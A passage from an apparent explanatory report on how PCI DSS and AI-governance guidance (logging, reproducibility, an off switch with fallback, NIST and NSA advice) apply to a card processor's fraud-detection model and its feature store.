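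PCI DSS may also not cover a feature store, because the standard mainly protects card data and the store may hold only averages and counts under internal customer codes. A firm that removed the card numbers might protect the store less, even though an intruder could still use it to get fraudulent payments approved. Whether the standard applies would depend partly on how the store connects to systems that hold card data.

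Many of the principles suit language models and AI agents better than fraud models. The Council recommends logging prompts and, where possible, the system's reasoning. For a fraud model, the equivalent is a log of the features, score and threshold. The Council also warns that AI systems often give different answers to the same input. A fraud model built from decision trees normally returns the same score each time, so the score is easier to check by running the model again.

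The Council also wants firms to be able to switch an AI system off easily. For a fraud model, this means switching to a fallback like the one for feature-store outages. The firm should rehearse the switch and measure how much fraud would get through while the model is off.

NIST's taxonomy and the data-security advice from the NSA and its partners fill some of the gaps, but neither is specific to card payments. The processor still has to decide how many disguised frauds it will tolerate, how long to wait before trusting a label and who may overrule a cardholder's dispute.
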